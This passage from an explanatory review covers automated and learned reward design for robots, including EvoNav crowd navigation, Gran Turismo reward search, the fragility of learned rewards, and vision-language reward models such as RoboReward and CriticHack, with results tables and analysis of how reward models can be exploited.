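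A vision-language judge has the same trouble detecting force and contact. On a scale from 0 to 1, its ratings of high-scoring policies differed from the benchmark's score by about 0.42 on average. The benchmark's own errors may explain some of that gap, but the ratings of people watching such clips differed from its score by only 0.23 on average. A judge that can't tell good policies from very good ones limits how far a method such as ERA-U can improve.

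### A crowd simulator and a racetrack

Training a policy for every candidate reward is expensive for a robot that has to learn its way through crowds. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, therefore search in three stages:

1. The language model writes and revises eight rewards over ten generations without any training. The system scores them on recorded trips, by how well each reward's ranking of the trips matches a simple rule. The rule puts success first, then progress, then collision.
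2. The system trains small policies for 8,000 steps on each reward. The language model sees their success rate, travel time, path length, distance from people and intrusions into people's predicted paths, and revises the rewards over 16 rounds.
3. Three rounds with full policies, trained for 10 million steps each, produce the final ranking.

The search starts from a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and −20 for a collision. Those two terms alone would make the robot accept a 33% risk of crashing. The starting reward also has a term meant to reward progress, but the printed code gives twice the robot's distance from its starting point, minus twice the length of its last step. A robot standing still six metres from the start would earn 12 points per step, more than the 10-point bonus for reaching the goal. This may be only a misprint, but if the experiments used the same code, the search began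 with a badly misspecified reward and must have repaired it.

Zhao and colleagues trained the same kind of network on rewards from several sources. The table shows the results when the simulated pedestrians varied in size and speed and could change their goals.

| Source of the reward | Success | Collisions | Intrusion ratio (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (CrowdNav++) | 89.35% | 7.88% | 4.18 |
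| Eureka | 86.71% | 10.03% | 7.26 |
| CARD | 91.35% | 6.12% | 7.20 |
| EvoNav | 93.22% | 4.47% | 7.71 |

EvoNav had the most successes and the fewest collisions. Zhao and colleagues estimate that its search cost $4.81, compared with $18.02 for CARD. But its robots intruded into people's predicted paths almost twice as much as those trained on the human experts' reward, and on average came slightly closer to people. These results fit poorly with the paper's description of robots that keep farther from crowds. The language model was given the intrusion figures, but nobody had specified how much intrusion an extra percentage point of success was worth, so the model made that trade-off when it ranked the rewards.

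All the tests used the same simulator as the search, which modelled an open square 12 metres across with up to 20 pedestrians, who avoided one another but ignored the robot. The results therefore don't show how the reward would work in a corridor, or among people who step aside. A second test was easier because it removed the random changes in the pedestrians.

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had no task score to guide their search for a reward function. They asked a language model for rewards that would make a racing game car "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, the model wrote ten rewards, and a filter chose five for training. A vision-language model described pairs of clips from the trained cars, and a language model used the descriptions to decide which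 car had driven better. One of the researchers then watched the winner and wrote comments for the next round.

They judged the final cars by their finishing positions in races against 19 of the game's own drivers. A car counted as valid only if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five cars trained with GT Sophy's reward. GT Sophy is a superhuman racing agent, and experts set its reward and penalties by hand. The table shows the results of ten searches with each version of the system.

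| Version | Valid cars | Cars that beat GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Five rewards trained per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five rewards per round, language model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

One person's comments thus made a large difference. Without human comments, the rewards tended to get worse from round to round, even though the automated judge agreed with human experts 74% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another (79%). The judge relied heavily on measurements from the game, and its agreement with the experts fell to 63% when it had only video.

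The filter probably contributed little. It used the trajectory alignment coefficient, which compares a reward's rankings with earlier judgements. In this task the coefficient became clearly better than guessing only after about 100 comparisons, but each search collected at most 40. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues also made nearly all the generated rewards match their best one almost perfectly by changing the weights. They retrained cars on two of these corrected rewards, and one car finished higher but still had more collisions than expected. Every race used the same car and track, so the study did not test whether the rewards work for other cars or tracks.

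### The score that guides the search

These studies differ in what they count as success, but they have the same gap in their testing.

| Study | What guided the search | Where the researchers tested the final rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Task score | Same tasks, new training runs |
| BIRD | Benchmark reward or success, or a vision-language judge | Same tasks; the recipes transferred to new tasks, but each reward served only one |
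| EvoNav | Ranking rule, then several measures of navigation | Same crowd simulator |
| Gran Turismo | Automated comparisons and one person's comments | Same car and track |

A search over reward functions improves whatever score guides it, so it moves the specification problem from the reward to the score or the judge. This can still help, because the score has to rank finished behaviour but no policy has to learn from it directly. It can therefore be as sparse as "arrived without a collision", and the designer can specify outcomes and leave the hints to the search. This partly settles the dispute between the two approaches, because anyone can check a hint by its effect on the outcome score.

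However, choosing the best of 40 or 80 policies is also optimisation. If the score leaves out contact force, the search won't reject a policy for pressing too hard. A person watching the policy may notice the fault, as the Gran Turismo comments suggest, but only if it is visible and occurs in the environments they watch.

### Learned rewards that fail to train a new agent

A designer who can't write a score can have people compare pairs of clips and train a network to predict their choices. The usual model assumes that a person prefers clip A to clip B with probability

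P(A preferred) = e^(G_A) / (e^(G_A) + e^(G_B))

where G_A and G_B are the sums of the network's rewards over the two clips. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Meanwhile an agent trains on the network's rewards and supplies new clips to compare.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) asked whether such a reward could also train a second agent from scratch. They generated the comparisons from a known true reward, so human error couldn't explain a failure. On the simulated runner Half-Cheetah, training the first agent for eight million steps instead of one million raised its true return but lowered the true return of new agents trained on the finished reward. They suggest that the more skilled first agent supplied mostly clips of good running, which left the reward network with little information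 about the clumsy movements every new agent starts with.

A learned reward can also fail in places where the network had little training data, as happened in a world of two rooms. The true reward was for staying in the inner room, so the first agent rarely visited the outer one. The network was therefore trained on few clips from the outer room and sometimes gave high rewards there by accident, much as the garden robot's reward for lava was arbitrary. Some new agents pursued these rewards and scored almost nothing on the true reward. Averaging five networks removed the problem in this small world, because their errors partly cancelled out.

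These were simple environments, and later results are more encouraging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* trained new agents on its corrected rewards for traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin, and the agents came close to the best performance. In the insulin task, though, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during reward correction. Designers may therefore need to retest a learned reward before using it with a new agent or a longer training run, even if it has already trained one good policy.

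### Rewards from watching video

Vision-language reward models remove the need to collect new comparisons for every task. They take a video and a written instruction and score how well the robot carried it out. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 such models on 2,831 recordings of 14 kinds of robot, using task descriptions kept out of the training data for their own models. The models scored each recording from 1 to 5, and the best, which the researchers had trained themselves, was off by 0.67 points on average. Accuracy varied greatly between robots and scenes. GPT-5, for example, had an average error of 0.28 on one set of recordings and 1.37 on another.

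They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks in settings that their model had never seen, and tested each policy 20 times.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

So their model was useful in new settings, though less useful than a person. Later work has tried to make such tests harder. *Robometer* (2026) points out that earlier large reward models had mostly been tested on robot arms, camera angles or scenes familiar from training, and tests its own model on unfamiliar tasks and robots. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) warns that some learned rewards misjudge scenes that mean the same thing but look different. *D&amp;A* (2026) used 54 recordings of 14 tasks new to every model. Two earlier methods, GVL and TOPReward, could not reliably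 compare these recordings, while simply prompting a strong general model worked far better.

There is some evidence for navigation too. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) used a reward model to adapt a robot's policy to two kinds of object search missing from the policy's original training data. Success rates were up to 10 percentage points higher than with the best earlier methods.

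A reward model that judges recordings accurately can still have a serious fault. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of several, using rewards from Robometer. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of failures in which the arm opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. When they trained on the simulator's record of success instead, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the rate of these failures by only 1.6, an increase that could be due to chance.

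Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but when the failure was a wrong-drawer one, it did so only 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. It had looked accurate overall because it gave most failures low scores.

Training made both outcomes more common because both scored higher than the behaviour they replaced. If a penalty keeps the new policy close to the original one, the best policy's probability for each outcome is the original probability multiplied by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the arm at first opens the right drawer 17% of the time, opens the wrong one 14% of the time and fails in other ways 69% of the time, which is close to the real starting point. With invented scores of 0.6, 0.55 and 0.1, and β = 0.5, the new probabilities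 are 31%, 23% and 46%. The arm opens the wrong drawer more often even though the right one scores higher. A designer who watched only the success rate would miss this, because that rate would rise steadily.

The fault carried over to a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials. Luo and colleagues also used the rule to make predictions before training. In a stacking task with three arrangements of blocks, they correctly predicted in which arrangement the robot would learn to stack the wrong block more often, and the rate there rose from 20% to 69%.

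Their repair redraws each video so that every object the instruction doesn't name stays in its original place, then scores the new version. An arm that opened the wrong drawer now appears to have achieved nothing. With this reward, the simulated arm's success rate rose by 14.1 points, while its wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. The method needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can redraw the scene. It also removes only the credit for moving the wrong object, so an arm that opened the right drawer violently could still receive the full reward.
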